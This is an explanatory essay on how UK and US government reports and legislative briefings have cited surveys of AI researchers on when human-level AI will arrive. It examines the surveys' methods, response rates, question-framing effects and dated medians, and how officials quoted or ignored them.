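# How governments, legislatures and international assessments use surveys of AI researchers on when human-level AI will arrive

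## What the researcher surveys ask and what their medians mean

In a researcher survey, people who publish at the leading conferences on artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will reach stated milestones. The milestone that draws most attention is machines outdoing people at every task. Governments, parliaments and international scientific bodies have reason to want a date for it, since it affects how soon they should write rules, fund safety research or prepare workers for change. The surveys provide dates with probabilities attached. Since 2016 officials have sometimes quoted the answers, sometimes paraphrased them and sometimes left them out.

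In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys that asked experts when human-level AI will arrive, the earliest from 1972. The largest surveys belong to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series that AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, ran with various collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Zhang and colleagues ran a related survey in 2019 with some of the same respondents.

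### Who answers

The organisers email everyone who published at certain venues in the year or so before, rather than choosing a panel of eminent people. For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues used five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR). In 2022 they had used only NeurIPS and ICML. They say that these people are experts in AI research but may have no particular skill at forecasting.

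Most researchers invited to these surveys don't reply. Zhang and colleagues contacted 2,652 authors in 2019, and 20% replied. A reader commenting under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put the 2023 rate at 15%, and suspected that researchers with no worries about AI had never opened the survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a 10% rate for December 2024, with 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 replies.

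A low response rate distorts the result only if non-respondents hold different views from respondents. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. In 2019 the respondents had weaker citation records than the non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities, though Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying level of bias. The tilt towards universities may matter more now. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the December 2024 wave think that it under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues used to collect addresses. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, and the academics were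 more sceptical about explosive growth. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that including more company researchers would make the median earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite worry, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their own field. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

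The mix of nationalities among respondents also affects the results. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

### From a questionnaire to a curve

The central question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

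HLMI is a higher bar than most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more common term in public debate. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, while HLMI also includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper than human workers. The choice of definition can affect survey results more than anything else. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% replied that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Officials can't directly compare that result with a forecast date for HLMI, because the two refer to different events.

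The organisers randomly assign respondents to one of two formats of the HLMI question. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents state in how many years the chance of HLMI will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that HLMI will be feasible within, usually, 10, 20 and 50 years. The two formats produce very different dates, although a respondent with a settled view would give consistent answers in both. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, when fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter.

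The wording alone changes the answer by 17 years, more than the 13-year change in the median between the 2022 and 2023 waves. The change between waves still looks genuine, because both waves used both question formats, and even the 2023 group with the later forecast, at 34 years, was below the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. To turn these into a full forecast, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a family of curves that two numbers (a shape and a scale) describe completely, as closely as they can to the three points. For respondent *i* this gives a function Fᵢ(t), the probability that HLMI is feasible by year t. Grace and colleagues then take the plain average over all n respondents:

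F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The survey median is the year in which F(t), the average of the respondents' probabilities, reaches 50%. Despite the name, it is not the date that the middle respondent gave. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the median is 2047, as it would be if all three had answered 50%. The median therefore doesn't show how much researchers disagree.

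Another way to combine the answers is to take the median shape and median scale across respondents and build one curve from those two numbers. Zhang and colleagues did this because outliers affect the result less. The 50% year hardly changed for their own data, but for the 2016 answers they got 2058, where the averaging method gives 2061. Both dates are cited for the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks that HLMI may never come.

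### The waves so far

| Wave | Fieldwork | Publication | Respondents analysed | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 2017 (preprint), 2018 (journal) | 352 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 16 September to 13 October 2019, with a corrected form on 10–14 March 2020 | June 2022 | 296 | 2060 (looser definition) |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 2022 (blog post), October 2025 (journal) | 738 | 2060 |
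| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | January 2024 (preprint), October 2025 (journal) | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The 2019 row needs care because Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about an easier milestone, "human-level" machine intelligence, which arrives when machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts' post *2022 AI expert survey results* treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable for that reason. An easier milestone should get an earlier date, but the 2019 answer was almost the same as those from 2016 and 2022. Perhaps opinion had shifted toward later dates in between, or perhaps respondents don't pay close attention to a milestone's exact wording. Zhang and colleagues also gave the original 2016 definition to 49 people whose answers they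 could match across both surveys. The group's combined median moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant in so small a group.

Each date is based on fewer people's answers than the sample size suggests, because respondents get only some of the questions. Of the 2,778 people in the 2023 wave, 1,714 gave usable forecasts for HLMI. Small discrepancies between citations are usually harmless. For example, Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 wave, while Grace and colleagues give 2060.

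Portfolio reports the 50% year for the December 2024 wave but not the 10% year, so a reader who relies on the press coverage can't tell how much probability respondents put on an early arrival.

### What "50% by 2047" says

For the 2023 figure, the one available for most of the recent official documents, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The forecast therefore arguably excludes a war over chip factories, a deep depression or a global halt to large training runs. An official who thinks such events likely should expect HLMI later than the median, and one considering a halt cannot use the median to predict what would happen after it.

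The 2047 median is one point on a curve. The same respondents gave a 10% chance that HLMI would arrive by 2027, which leaves 40% for the two decades from then to 2047 and 50% for the years after. Reading 2047 as a predicted date misses the 10% chance of arrival within four years of the survey and the possibility that HLMI will still not have arrived in 2060.

Individual forecasts are spread across the whole century and beyond. Grace and colleagues plot a random sample of them behind the combined curve, which has a shaded band showing its 95% confidence interval. The band shows how precisely the survey estimates the average opinion, and it is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. Grace and colleagues explain that it narrowed because more people took part, and that respondents disagreed as widely as before.

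Respondents expect full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, much later. They gave it a 50% chance by 2116 in the 2023 wave and, according to Portfolio, by 2098 in the December 2024 wave. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates for two such similar milestones are decades apart, but consider a framing effect one possible cause.

Because the two questions produce such different medians, an official can pick a date to suit the argument by choosing the question. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), a reanalysis of the survey data, Tom Adamczewski proposed replacing the single median year with two points on a distribution that covers both questions. These are a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. His shortest version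 for a general reader is that full automation is most likely to become feasible between those two years. This range is clumsier than "2047" but better reflects how much the respondents know. It is less useful to anyone worried about early arrival, because pooling the questions dilutes the earlier HLMI answers and the 20% point gives no information about the next few years.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own subfield had covered since they began working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question, which is mildly reassuring. But the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks in both, such as folding laundry or writing simple code, moved only 1.0 years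 earlier on average. Some difference is natural because distant dates have more room to move. A gap this large, though, suggests that part of the HLMI change was a general shift of mood in the year after ChatGPT's launch, on a question to which few respondents had a worked-out answer.

### How old the opinions are

Grace and colleagues closed the 2023 questionnaire on 24 October. They posted the preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), on 5 January 2024 and revised it on 30 April. The journal version appeared in October 2025, so an official who cites it correctly will give a date two years later than the opinions it reports.

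The results of the 2019 and December 2024 waves took far longer to become public. Zhang and colleagues collected most of their answers in the autumn of 2019 and published in June 2022. Katja Grace, who leads the series, still marked the December 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of 31 October 2025, and they came out in September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork. Until then, the newest published HLMI median in the series was 2047. An official report quoting that median in August 2026 would have been using opinions 34 months old, although the December 2024 respondents had already given a median of 2042.

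The median moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year, and by another five in the following 14 months. Because the median can shift this quickly, the date of the fieldwork is more informative than the date of publication for any official citation.

### The other sources officials can use

Researcher surveys compete with four other kinds of evidence about timing.

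An expert panel is a fixed group that organisers question repeatedly, so changes in the answers reflect changes of mind rather than a new sample. The main example is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP questions computer scientists, economists and technologists every month and compares their answers with the general public's.

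A laboratory forecast is an arrival date or probability given publicly by a leader or employee of a company building frontier AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's findings, reports that industry leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, earlier than LEAP's panel does.

A forecasting platform is a website, such as Metaculus, that combines many people's probability forecasts on a precisely worded question. Anyone can look up the current combined forecast on any day.

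A time-horizon trend tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The research organisation METR maintains the measure, and forecasters now use it as a yardstick. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's median expert expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Of the four, only this one starts from tests of what AI systems can do, but those tests cover only software tasks, so using them to forecast HLMI requires a judgement about everything else people do for a living.

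## Government foresight reports

Governments commission foresight reports to describe several possible futures, so that officials can test their plans against each one. The writers usually leave out probabilities, which are what researcher surveys provide, so it isn't obvious that surveys belong in these reports. In October 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which works under the government's chief scientific adviser, gave a range of survey dates for human-level AI. Its June 2026 study of where AI might be by 2030 cited no researcher survey about timing.

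### Survey dates in the 2023 paper

GO-Science wrote the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The government used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models. Between April and September, GO-Science reviewed the literature and consulted more than 50 experts.

They called quantitative forecasting in general a limited tool, because it depends on assumptions about the future and often draws on a narrow pool of experts. An AI forecast could easily miss what several systems might achieve together, or how regulation and public acceptance might slow uptake. They thought forecasts worked better alongside qualitative judgement.

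The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote that surveys' questions and definitions differ so much that direct comparison is difficult, and that surveys can suffer from small samples, poor design and selection bias. Definitions do differ, as the looser milestone in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey shows. Small samples were a problem for some surveys, but the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI had 738 respondents. On selection bias, GO-Science cited only a blog post in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell questioned the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of AI killing everyone. Because that claim is about extinction, her objections bear on forecasts of arrival dates only where they concern who answered the survey.

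Despite these doubts, GO-Science used the surveys. One paragraph of the paper contains four kinds of estimate, which the table below sets out.

| Whose estimate | Date | What the date means |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and others in surveys from 2011 to 2022 | 2040 to 2068 | Years by which "human level AI" has a 50% likelihood |
| Some public surveys and prediction platforms | "Much sooner" | No year given |
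| Experts whom GO-Science consulted | 2025 to 2070, or never | Arrival of "an initial AGI", no probability given |
| Several people at frontier laboratories | Within 5 to 10 years (2028 to 2033) | "Some form of AGI" is a possibility |

Officials presented the surveys alongside company opinion and forecasting platforms, but the four rows measure different things. A 50% likelihood is a much stronger claim than a possibility. The milestones also differ between rows. The Metaculus question that GO-Science cited is about the first "weakly general" AI system, which is presumably easier to build than the human-level AI in the surveys. Some of the gap between the surveys and the other sources therefore comes from the wording. GO-Science noted that its own consultation was not a large survey and did not claim to have a representative sample.

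The range of 2040 to 2068 has no footnote, and a reader cannot easily trace either end of it. GO-Science's list of surveys starts with a 1973 article and includes the 2016 and 2022 waves, which gave medians of 2061 and 2060, so the two ends must come from other surveys or other ways of calculating the result. A more serious problem is that readers could mistake the range for a margin of uncertainty, when it only shows how far the surveys' medians differ from each other. Even the survey with the earliest median, 2040, gives a 50% chance that human-level AI comes before then, and GO-Science gave no figure for how much of that chance falls in the next few years. The paper describes five scenarios for 2030, so the chance of arrival by 2030 was the figure it most needed. GO-Science did tell readers that answers varied significantly between respondents, which the median alone would have hidden.

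### Whom to believe

GO-Science pointed out that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it. A company that seems close to a powerful model finds it easier to attract investment and users, and the users' data help to improve the next model. GO-Science judged it "highly likely" that such incentives influence what industry figures say in public and in private. The paper reproduces the probability scale used by UK intelligence analysts, on which "highly likely" means 80–90%.

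GO-Science accepted that company staff may know more than outsiders about the timing and abilities of their next models, and that independent experts generally cannot inspect how the current ones work. But it suggested no way to separate what insiders know from what they have reason to exaggerate. The paper therefore gave officials reason to discount the laboratories' estimate of 5 to 10 years, but no way to judge how large the discount should be.

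GO-Science called it "almost certain", meaning 95–100% on the same scale, that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years if their makers kept access to data, computing power, money and skills. It did not use the scale to say how likely AGI was by any date, and wrote only that AGI's development was not inevitable.

GO-Science's experts were split over how AGI might come about. Some thought that applying more computing power and data to existing designs would continue to produce breakthroughs. Others expected this approach to reach its limits and thought that new designs and better hardware would be necessary. GO-Science listed what would have to happen for the current approach to falter: a shortage of computing power, a shortage of good data, an end to the gains from scale, or weak adoption. This list is arguably more useful to an official than the survey range or a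 median of 2060, because a government can watch for each of these developments.

GO-Science concluded that a focus on AGI may not be productive, because the risk from a model depends on what it can do and how people use it, whether or not it matches people at every task. A future model might far surpass humans at some tasks and lag at others. Nobody would call it AGI, but it could still be dangerous. GO-Science therefore organised the paper around particular abilities, such as planning, memory and acting without supervision, and suggested developing ways to measure them.

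The argument for setting AGI aside gives officials a reason to prepare whether the median forecast is 2040 or 2068, and GO-Science wrote that investing now in measures against frontier AI risks would probably help with some later ones. GO-Science would have reached the same conclusions without the survey range. But the timing of dangerous abilities still matters, and GO-Science acknowledged that it was unclear which ones would develop and when. It could have used the surveys' forecasts for narrower tasks here, but did not.

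### A different number for the Bletchley summit

The UK government attached GO-Science's paper as an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), its main discussion paper for the summit. *Frontier AI* also cites researcher surveys but gives a different figure, reporting that in some surveys of people who publish on machine learning, the "median respondent" put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035 above 10%.

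The sourcing is much better here. A footnote identifies three surveys (the 2016 and 2022 waves and the one by Zhang and colleagues) and gives each one's sample size and response rate. It also notes that critics had faulted the 2022 wave, partly for its 17% response rate, and that the organisers of the other two surveys had looked for response bias and not found much, though there could still be bias in things they had not measured. "The median respondent" is a loose description, because the usual published figure is an average of all the respondents' forecast curves, but otherwise an official could check the claim.

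The two papers used overlapping evidence but gave very different impressions. A 50% chance somewhere between 2040 and 2068 sounds like a matter for a later government, while a chance of more than 10% by 2035 sounds like something to prepare for now, as governments do for other unlikely but serious events. Both estimates can be true of the same probability curve. The 10% year is probably the better choice for a summit about risk, because being unprepared would do the most harm if AI arrived early. However, readers who saw only that figure would not learn that the surveys' medians lay decades later unless they also read the annex.

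The UK government then compared the surveys with other evidence. As evidence for early arrival, it cited OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who think companies may build human-level AI this decade. It also cited forecasts based on computing costs and research spending, which sometimes give the same figure as the surveys, a more than 10% chance by 2035. As evidence against early arrival, it wrote that many researchers, if not most, do not expect AI that generally matches humans within twenty years, and that confident predictions of breakthroughs have often failed.

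The doubters mostly agree with the surveys, although the report presented them as "other researchers", as if they didn't. A survey that gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2060 gives it less than a 50% chance by 2043, which was then twenty years away. Someone who thinks that AI will probably not match humans by 2043 can consistently put the chance by 2035 at 10%. The surveys do conflict with the views of people who put the chance close to zero, and of company leaders who expect success within a few years.

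The discussion paper also cites a 2023 exercise that scored predictions from the 2016 wave, to support its statement that progress had greatly surpassed expert predictions in many areas and fallen short in others. The government used this to show how fast and uneven progress had been. It did not discuss whether researchers who had predicted too late a date for many tasks might also be doing so for human-level AI, which would have strengthened the case for the 2035 figure.

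The government recommended little based on these dates. It concluded that more research into AI risk was necessary, and warned that people would have less time to prepare if AI began to speed up AI research. The surveys helped to establish that early arrival was not a fringe idea. A 10% chance is enough for that, and such a modest conclusion would hold even if the figure were quite inaccurate.

### From dates to scenarios

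GO-Science's 2023 paper contained short versions of five scenarios. The full versions are in its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The cover is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish the report until April 2025. GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts across the two reports. The scenarios do not present the experts' opinions as survey answers.

Staff and experts listed 27 important uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five: capability, access, safety, level of use, and international cooperation. For each group they described two extreme outcomes in 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. GO-Science removed the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. They did not vote on which were most likely. GO-Science called the resulting scenarios plausible, meaning the experts generally felt they could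 happen, and repeated that scenarios are not predictions.

The upper end of the capability scale is an "initial AGI" that sets its own goals and improves itself. Two of the five scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", score 5 out of 5 for capability. Both are set in 2030, ten years before the earliest survey median in GO-Science's own paper. This is consistent with the surveys, since a median of 2040 or 2060 leaves room for a small chance of arrival by 2030, and scenarios are a reasonable way to examine small chances. But neither the format nor the scores show how small the chance is, so someone who sees advanced AI in two of the five scenarios could easily infer a 40% chance.

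GO-Science reported that many experts doubted AGI would arrive soon without new model designs, while others, including some who build the models, were more optimistic. It noted that many people thought the risks justified planning for AGI. This argument for contingency planning applies whether the chance of AGI arriving soon is 10% or 50%.

The 2023 survey wave's median of 2047 came out in January 2024, the month on the scenarios' cover, while GO-Science was finishing this work. It still fell within the range of 2040 to 2068, though near the early end. The scenarios never mention a median, so they didn't need revising when it moved by 13 years, which is a practical advantage for a document that waits more than a year for publication.

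### No likelihoods in the 2026 edition

The government published a new edition, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), on 15 June 2026. GO-Science worked on it with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It groups five scenarios under three paths for AI progress up to 2030. AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most people at most of them if progress continues, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them if progress takes off.

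GO-Science ruled estimates of likelihood out of scope, leaving readers to judge the odds themselves. It also argued, as a matter of principle, that risk can be calculated but that more data and calculation do not help under deep uncertainty. That claim is too strong. Nobody can compute the odds of a take-off by 2030, but a department with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend preparing for one, and its decision implies some view of the odds.

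Consistent with the change of approach, the reference list contains no researcher survey on timing, forecasting platform or expert panel. For the pace of progress, GO-Science relied mainly on trends, including work by the research group Epoch AI and METR's measurements of time horizons. It reported that the length of software task AI can complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That growth implies a doubling roughly every 3 months, but an annex puts the doubling time at about 7 months. GO-Science did not reconcile the two rates, which lead to very different projections over four years. It warned that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability, and that the high-capability scenarios do not simply extend one trend.

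The report still discusses AGI, but gives conditions instead of dates. AGI could come significantly later than 2030 if today's designs have fundamental limits that require a major change of approach. It could come before 2030 if developers can scale up current methods fast enough, for example if skills that AI learns on easily checked tasks, such as coding, carry over to tasks where success is hard to verify. GO-Science told policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before AGI arrives. This advice repeats the 2023 conclusion. The report itself uses two definitions. Its glossary defines AGI as human-level performance across *most* cognitive tasks, while its annex requires AGI to do *any* cognitive task a human can.

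How many of the five scenarios contain AGI by 2030 depends on the definition. Under the glossary's definition, three do, because AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks in the scenarios where progress continues or takes off. Under the annex's definition, perhaps only "Take-Off" does. None of the five clearly describes high-level machine intelligence, which also includes physical work. Even in "Take-Off", the automation of physical labour lags behind, and GO-Science described it only as increasingly likely by 2040.

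Although GO-Science ruled out giving likelihoods, it made some judgements about them when it chose the scenarios. The 2024 scenario with the weakest AI was "AI Disappoints". GO-Science replaced it in 2026 with "Slow Burn", partly because it thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively. In "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030, and even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than today's. The whole set of plausible futures has moved towards more capable AI. This is an opinion about timelines, probably a well-founded one given how fast AI improved between the two editions, but GO-Science attached no probability to it that anyone could later check.

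GO-Science did not explain why it left the surveys out. One possible reason is their age, since the newest published median, 2047, came from answers that were by then 32 months old. Another may be that a median in the 2040s seems to have little bearing on 2030. But the same respondents also gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, a harder milestone than anything in "Take-Off", GO-Science's most extreme scenario. That figure would have helped GO-Science justify the scenario's inclusion to a sceptical department.

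GO-Science still drew on company opinion, citing an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for the statement that frontier companies confidently assert that they know how to build AGI. It added that experts disagree over what is needed. The outside experts who reviewed or advised on the report included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and a larger number of academics and policy researchers. All of them could influence the scenarios, but readers cannot see what any of them thought about timing, whereas a published survey includes its questions and the spread of its answers.

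### How departments use papers that are not policy

The two 2023 papers and the 2026 scenarios all state that they are not government policy, so it would be wrong to quote 2040–2068, or 10% by 2035, as the UK government's forecast. The papers are better evidence of the assumptions officials thought reasonable to give colleagues.

They may have more influence in that role than the disclaimers suggest. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, wrote in the foreword to the 2026 edition that she wanted it to become a shared baseline for thinking about AI across government. Twelve departments, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in the workshops, as did the AI Security Institute. GO-Science reports that departments widely used the earlier set to test their policies.

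It describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to test its plans for health and care. The department treated high AI capability as a fixed assumption and focused on how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI. It therefore kept "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows.

It is reasonable to test a health system against difficult cases, and the three chosen put more strain on it than the two left out. But GO-Science had declined to estimate whether AI progress would slow, and the department's exercise proceeded as if it would not. The exercise therefore cannot show what would happen if the health service reorganised around AI that arrived ten years late. A survey median of 2047, despite its faults, would have given participants a reason to consider that possibility.

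## National strategies and research papers written for legislatures

Strategies and legislative research papers carry more authority than foresight reports because governments use strategies to set priorities, and lawmakers rely on their researchers to tell them what they can safely assume. In October 2016, months after AI Impacts collected answers for its first survey wave, the White House published two documents that put human-level AI decades away. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to start planning for human-level AI.

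### Four dates in one report

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. White House staff had prepared for it by holding five public workshops and collecting 161 written responses from the public. The report defined "General AI", or AGI, as a future system at least as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks", which is an easier milestone to reach than the surveys' high-level machine intelligence.

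The report contains four statements about when general AI will arrive.

| Where it appears | What it says about timing | Support given |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | "Very unlikely" in the next 20 years, so before about 2036 | None |
| Main text | Not "for at least decades" | "Consensus of the private-sector expert community" |
| Footnote to the main text | Expert opinion ranges from 2030 to centuries from now | None |
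| Chapter on monitoring AI | Half of the researchers in a survey thought it at least 50% likely by 2040 | A 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom |

The second statement is the best known. The council wrote that its Committee on Technology agreed with the private-sector consensus, but it named none of the experts behind that consensus. Its own footnote, which gives estimates ranging from 2030 to several centuries away, undermines the claim that experts agreed on timing.

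The cover letter and the survey are even harder to reconcile. A researcher who thinks general AI is 50% likely by 2040 but "very unlikely" by 2036 would have to believe that nearly all of the 50% falls within four years, which few people would. Half of the respondents gave general AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, so many of them must have disagreed with the two officials who signed the letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer. The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but did not use the survey to test the statement, some 15 pages earlier, that general AI is decades away.

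The council leaned towards later dates for several reasons. It noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. It cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years. It also warned against assuming that a machine that does one task well is close to doing everything. These are good reasons to doubt early dates, but the council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. That finding applies equally to a forecast that general AI will not arrive for 20 years. The council also noted that progress since about 2010 had been faster than experts expected, with the best error rate on an image-recognition test falling from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015.

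AI Impacts had already run a survey in 2016 that suited the council's purpose better, but did not publish it until 2017. Its median of 2061 fits "at least decades" far better than the council's older figure of 2040. The 2040 figure may have lasted longer in official use, since it is also the early end of the range that the UK's GO-Science gave in 2023.

In 2016 the late date came from the private sector, but by 2023 people at frontier companies were giving the early dates. GO-Science suspected that commercial interest influenced their estimates. Companies had reason to talk up their prospects in 2016 too, so commercial interest alone can't explain the change. Either opinion in the industry had moved a long way or the two governments had consulted very different people.

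### What the White House concluded

The council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it thought the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the worries were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

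If that is right, the date hardly matters, and an official could accept the conclusion while believing the survey's date of 2040. But the claim that the two sets of policies are almost the same holds only for measures such as safety research, which are worth having in either case. It doesn't hold for measures that are expensive and pay off only if general AI comes soon, such as a crash programme to build it or a limit on the training of the largest models. On those, an official who expected general AI in 2036 would decide differently from one who expected it in 2061. The council could avoid this problem in 2016 because nobody with much influence was proposing such measures to it, or at least it discussed none.

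The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of highly capable AI, called the report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). It welcomed the council's acknowledgement of the debate about AI risk and its recommendation of research on longer-term capabilities. It also quoted the passage on "decades", which appeared in the same paragraph as the recommendation. This suggests that MIRI cared less about the forecast than about the research money.

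The council also wanted to notice if it was wrong. It wrote that surveys of expert judgement are useful, especially when repeated often enough to measure changes of opinion, and suggested forecasting tournaments and prediction markets as other sources of frequent estimates. It recommended that a subcommittee of officials from across government monitor AI, report regularly to senior leaders on progress towards milestones, and update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed. It also asked industry to keep the government informed, including about how likely companies were to reach a milestone soon.

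When officials asked researchers at the workshops which milestones would signal that general AI was approaching, they got three kinds of answer:

- A single system could take on broader and less structured work, as a robot would if it did all routine housework as well as a person.
- Researchers could find one method for problems that had previously needed several.
- Researchers could solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned in one task to another. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and then picks up Chinese-to-French translation, or writing poetry in Russian, much faster.

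Officials can check a list like this against events more easily than a median date. By the early 2020s, language models could do most of what the transfer-learning example describes, well within the 20 years in which the cover letter called general AI very unlikely. Someone keeping the list up to date would have had reason to revisit the forecast then. The council also foresaw that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive, and this difficulty now affects the surveys' coverage of company researchers.

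### Decades away as a reason to spend

A second team worked on the companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which sets priorities for federal research money. The plan states that "there is no general consensus" but that most AI researchers believe general AI is still decades away. The council's first document, published the same month, reported a consensus. The difference may be because the first document describes the views of private-sector experts and the second describes those of AI researchers. Neither document states how many people were asked.

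The plan gives no source for "most AI researchers". It could have cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, as the companion report did, but the survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, only 24 years after the plan, and "decades away" suggests a longer wait.

The companion report used the late date as part of its case for keeping superintelligence out of current policy. The plan treated it as a reason to start early, because general AI would require "a long-term, sustained research effort". The plan argued that the government has to fund long-term research because companies invest in work that will pay them back soon and neglect work whose benefits are distant or spread across society. It gave the World Wide Web and deep learning as examples of ideas that needed more than 30 years of research before they changed everyday technology.

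This argument for spending depends more than it first appears on general AI arriving late. If general AI were ten years away, companies would probably see a profit in building it, and the case for public money would shift from helping to create it towards making it safe. The plan did call for some safety research. It noted that AI systems might eventually rewrite their own software, and asked for work on confining systems during evaluation, checking that they keep to their designers' goals and inferring what users value. It didn't connect any of this to a date or estimate how long the research would take. A survey's estimates for the early years would have been most useful for comparing the time safety research needs with the time available.

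### "Many decades" in papers for Congress

The Congressional Research Service writes briefings for members of the US Congress and their staff, who often have no other neutral source on a technical subject. Its *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, published by January 2019, contains a one-sentence forecast: "Experts generally agree" that it will be "many decades" before the field develops general AI. The service defined this as human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks, which is somewhat looser than the White House's "full range".

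The same sentence appears in the November 2019 and November 2020 editions of the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, but the figures around it changed. The 2019 edition put US venture capital investment in AI research at $8 billion for 2018, and the 2020 edition put it at $18.5 billion for 2019. The figure for the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending rose from $927 million in the 2020 fiscal year to $2.5 billion in the 2021 fiscal year, though the second sum also includes spending on autonomy. The analysts updated these figures but apparently saw no reason to reconsider the forecast.

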